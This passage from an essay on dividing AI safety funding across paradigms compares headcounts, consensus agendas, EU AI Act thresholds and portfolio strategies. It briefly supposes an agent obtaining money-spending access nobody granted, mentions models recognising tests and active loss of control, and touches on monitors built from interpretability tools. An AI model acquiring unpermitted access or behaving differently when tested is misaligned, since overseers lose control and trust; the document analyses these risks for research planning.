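| Reinforcement learning safety | 30 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Brain-like AGI | 1 |

Most of the others are at organisations with mixed agendas. The one person in the last row is Steven Byrnes. The real division is therefore even more lopsided than the invented 1,000 to 20, though less certain. The estimates assign each organisation to a single topic, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability. They also miss many academics and Chinese groups, and list one organisation twice. The field has kept growing, and its research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

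Nobody publishes a reliable breakdown of funding by paradigm, but large grants show that a paradigm's share of funding can differ from its share of researchers. The estimates list one person at ARIA, a British research agency, under provably safe AI, yet ARIA launched a £59 million programme on guaranteed safe AI in 2024. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million for technical research, most of it on language models and other neural networks. LawZero's promised 300 million Canadian dollars is more than both combined. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI therefore look much less neglected when measured by funding than by headcount, while research on brain-like AGI looks neglected on both measures.

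### Priorities by agreement and by payoff

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) and its 2026 successor are the broadest attempts to agree on a research agenda. A committee of senior researchers drafted the 2025 agenda from the first International AI Safety Report and other published agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025 to discuss the draft, and the committee revised it until it reflected broad agreement. A similar process in May 2026 included people from 13 countries.

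This process identifies research that many experts consider useful. It does not estimate how much the research would reduce expected loss or how many people already work on it. Contributors in 2026 still disagreed about how to rank the topics. Relying on agreement also tends to favour familiar problems, because a topic that few people study has few people to argue for it.

The 2025 document has three parts: assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 version adds societal resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand and recover from failures. It also ties its priorities to recent events, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and models that recognise when they are being tested. A companion report covers managing agents.

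Both documents focus on general-purpose AI and have no section on symbolic AI or brain-like AGI. Many of their topics, such as filtering training data and reading a model's written reasoning, apply only to learned systems. The 2025 document does have a separate section on designs with guaranteed safety, and it includes a proposal to train systems that lack agency. The 2026 document covers guaranteed safety only in a short passage, which calls current methods impractical for leading systems, and it replaces the proposal for systems without agency with advice to confine agents to restricted environments. It still recommends non-agentic AI as a guardrail, but the agenda has moved from replacing agents towards containing them.

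Resilience partly protects against the risks of this narrowing. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better prepared for a failure of any kind of AI.

Anthropic's interpretability team chose its priorities by how soon the work would be useful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team is moving away from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks and towards safety work that can help within 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

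An 18-month deadline makes sense if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years. It also ties safety research more closely to the current paradigm, because nobody can test a tool on brain-like AGI in that time. If every team used the same deadline, nobody would prepare for a paradigm that arrives later.

### Where European law draws the line

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Under Recital 12, this covers both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", but excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The definition therefore probably includes a symbolic planner but not Knight Capital's trading program.

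The rules on systemic risk are much narrower. They apply to general-purpose AI models with "high-impact capabilities", and Article 51 presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Under Article 55, developers of such models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

In practice, only large neural networks reach this threshold. A processor that performs a trillion operations per second would need more than 300,000 years to reach it, and a hand-written symbolic system may need no training. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its autonomy, tools and number of users.

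Brain-like AGI could fall below the threshold. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match the human brain. At that rate, 30 years of learning would take about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, the presumption would not apply to it. A measure that identifies today's most capable models may therefore fail when the paradigm changes.

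### Risk may follow use and institutions

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned against setting safety priorities mainly by a paradigm's prominence in research. They argued that important safety problems come with widespread use, which may depend more on social factors than on the technology. For example, personal assistants were widely used by 2020, although the techniques behind them were not especially prominent.

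Institutions matter for a similar reason. The 2026 Singapore document says that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, but that developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them. Better incentives might therefore reduce risk more than another technical discovery.

This is a strong argument against funding only technical research. In the running example, the expected losses for the three paradigms total 9.1. A reform that halved the chance of losing control under every paradigm would reduce that total by 4.55, while research that halved it for learned agents alone would reduce it by 3.0. If both cost the same, the reform would be the better choice, and choosing it would not require knowing which paradigm comes first.

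But the choice of technique affects what institutions can do. A regulator can more easily make a bank explain why it refused a loan if the bank uses a decision tree instead of a deep neural network. Ranking paradigms helps identify where institutions lack the technical tools they need, so a funder should list institutional work alongside the paradigms instead of treating it as a rival theory of risk.

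### Permissions as the unit

Another proposal is to rank systems by what people permit them to do. Anyone can check whether an agent may spend money or control a power station, and the answer does not depend on whether the agent counts as neural or neurosymbolic. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems work roughly this way, since they depend largely on uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure.

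Suppose two kinds of system have these rates of serious failure, which are invented:

| Failures per million tasks | Can only read documents | Can spend money |
|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 1 | 100 |
| Symbolic planner | 0.5 | 40 |

Removing permission to spend money cuts failures by a factor of 80 to 100, compared with 2 to 2.5 for replacing the learned agent with a symbolic planner. Anyone deciding how to deploy a system should therefore consider permissions first.

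The advantage shrinks if the system can obtain access that nobody gave it. If the read-only learned agent finds a way to spend money in 2% of tasks, its failure rate rises to (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × 100), or about 3 per million. At 20% of tasks, the rate is about 21 per million. Its official permissions are then a poor measure of the danger. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, and active loss of control would be an extreme version.

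Permissions are therefore the better unit for managing passive loss of control and ordinary accidents. For active loss of control, a funder also needs to know which systems are likely to stay within their limits, and that depends partly on the technique. Permissions are also less useful for planning long-term research, because nobody has decided what access future systems will have.

### Present harms

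Some researchers object to ranking paradigms by catastrophic risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses the term "distraction argument" for the objection that focusing on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially people in marginalised groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk may exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures in general.

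Silva's evidence shows that safety papers rarely discuss present harms. Only 11% mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva also points out that most leading developers' safety frameworks have no threshold at which discrimination would trigger safeguards, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

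It is less clear whether safety research crowds out this work. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7%. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, below safety's 6.4%. Paper counts are also a poor measure of money and political attention, where the distraction argument may be stronger.

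Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh present their review of 383 papers as evidence that AI safety is already broad. The most common risk in those papers was noisy or unusual data, and a small minority discussed existential risk. But they searched for the words "safe", "robust" and "align", which brings in many papers on ordinary reliability. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk happens. The review therefore shows that a broad tradition exists, but it does not establish what motivates the field as a whole. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stress that they do not want to diminish the importance of existential risk.

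The objection is partly right, because a score for loss of control leaves out discrimination and privacy and so cannot determine how much to spend on them. One solution is to set the budget for present harms separately and use the ranking only to divide the budget for loss of control.

Some projects could serve both safety and ethics. Ethics researchers want automated decisions to be transparent to the people they affect, and safety researchers want to know why a model acts as it does. But few people from the two fields work together. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between safety and ethics, and found that 83% of the links between co-authors were within the same field. A funder who paid for joint projects might therefore find useful work that neither group would do alone.

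### Deep uncertainty and a spread of bets

Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on a list of possible outcomes. Estimates of which paradigm will come first may be that uncertain. A funder could then spread her money across paradigms so that the result is tolerable whichever one arrives. This is a reason to spread it in addition to diminishing returns.

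Suppose a funder can pay for three kinds of research. The invented figures are the expected loss each would remove if it received her whole budget.

| Research | If learned agents come first | If brain-like AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| On learned agents | 10 | 1 |
| On brain-like AGI | 0 | 12 |
| On methods that work for both | 5 | 5 |

If she won't put a probability on either outcome, she can choose the plan with the best worst case. Research on shared methods removes 5 in either case. Giving 57% of the budget to learned agents and 43% to brain-like AGI removes about 5.7 in either case, so research that applies everywhere is not always the safest choice.

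The mixture provides insurance but can reduce the average benefit. Suppose the funder is confident that learned agents have an 80% chance of coming first. Spending everything on them would then remove (0.80 × 10) + (0.20 × 1) = 8.2 on average, and the mixture would remove about 30% less. The mixture makes sense if she distrusts the 80% estimate, but not if she has good evidence for it.

A more realistic portfolio might look like this, again with invented shares:

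| Share | Work | What would change the share |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Monitoring, oversight and testing of learned agents | Other funders cover the best projects |
| 20% | Secure computers, access limits and incident response | Most organisations adopt them |
| 12% | Reward functions for brain-like AGI | A small system learns unfamiliar skills as quickly as a person |
| 8% | Safer designs, such as Scientist AI | A working version succeeds or fails in realistic tests |
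| 5% | Watching for new paradigms, with some money in reserve | An unfamiliar approach starts to match leading models |

The last column matters as much as the first because a portfolio depends on estimates of risk and progress, and should change when they do. If a funder would keep the same shares after doubling her probability for brain-like AGI, her estimates are not affecting her decision.

Splitting safety funding equally among paradigms is usually a way to avoid choosing between them. Dividing $10 million equally among the 14 technique categories in the publication study would give each about $714,000, enough for a few researchers. Evolutionary methods would get as much as neural networks, although almost nobody expects evolutionary methods to produce dangerous systems first. Some of the teams might also be too small to achieve anything.

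A long list of projects can also be less diverse than it looks. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training are different kinds of research, but in their present form all three mostly study neural networks. A funder who supports only these is betting on a single paradigm, which may be wise but should be a deliberate choice.

The balance of effort across the whole field matters more than the balance within any one organisation. A small foundation does not need to copy the table above if other funders already spend heavily on learned agents. It could put all its money into brain-like AGI safety and still make the field more balanced. Individual researchers can specialise for the same reason, and few could do good work on five paradigms at once anyway.
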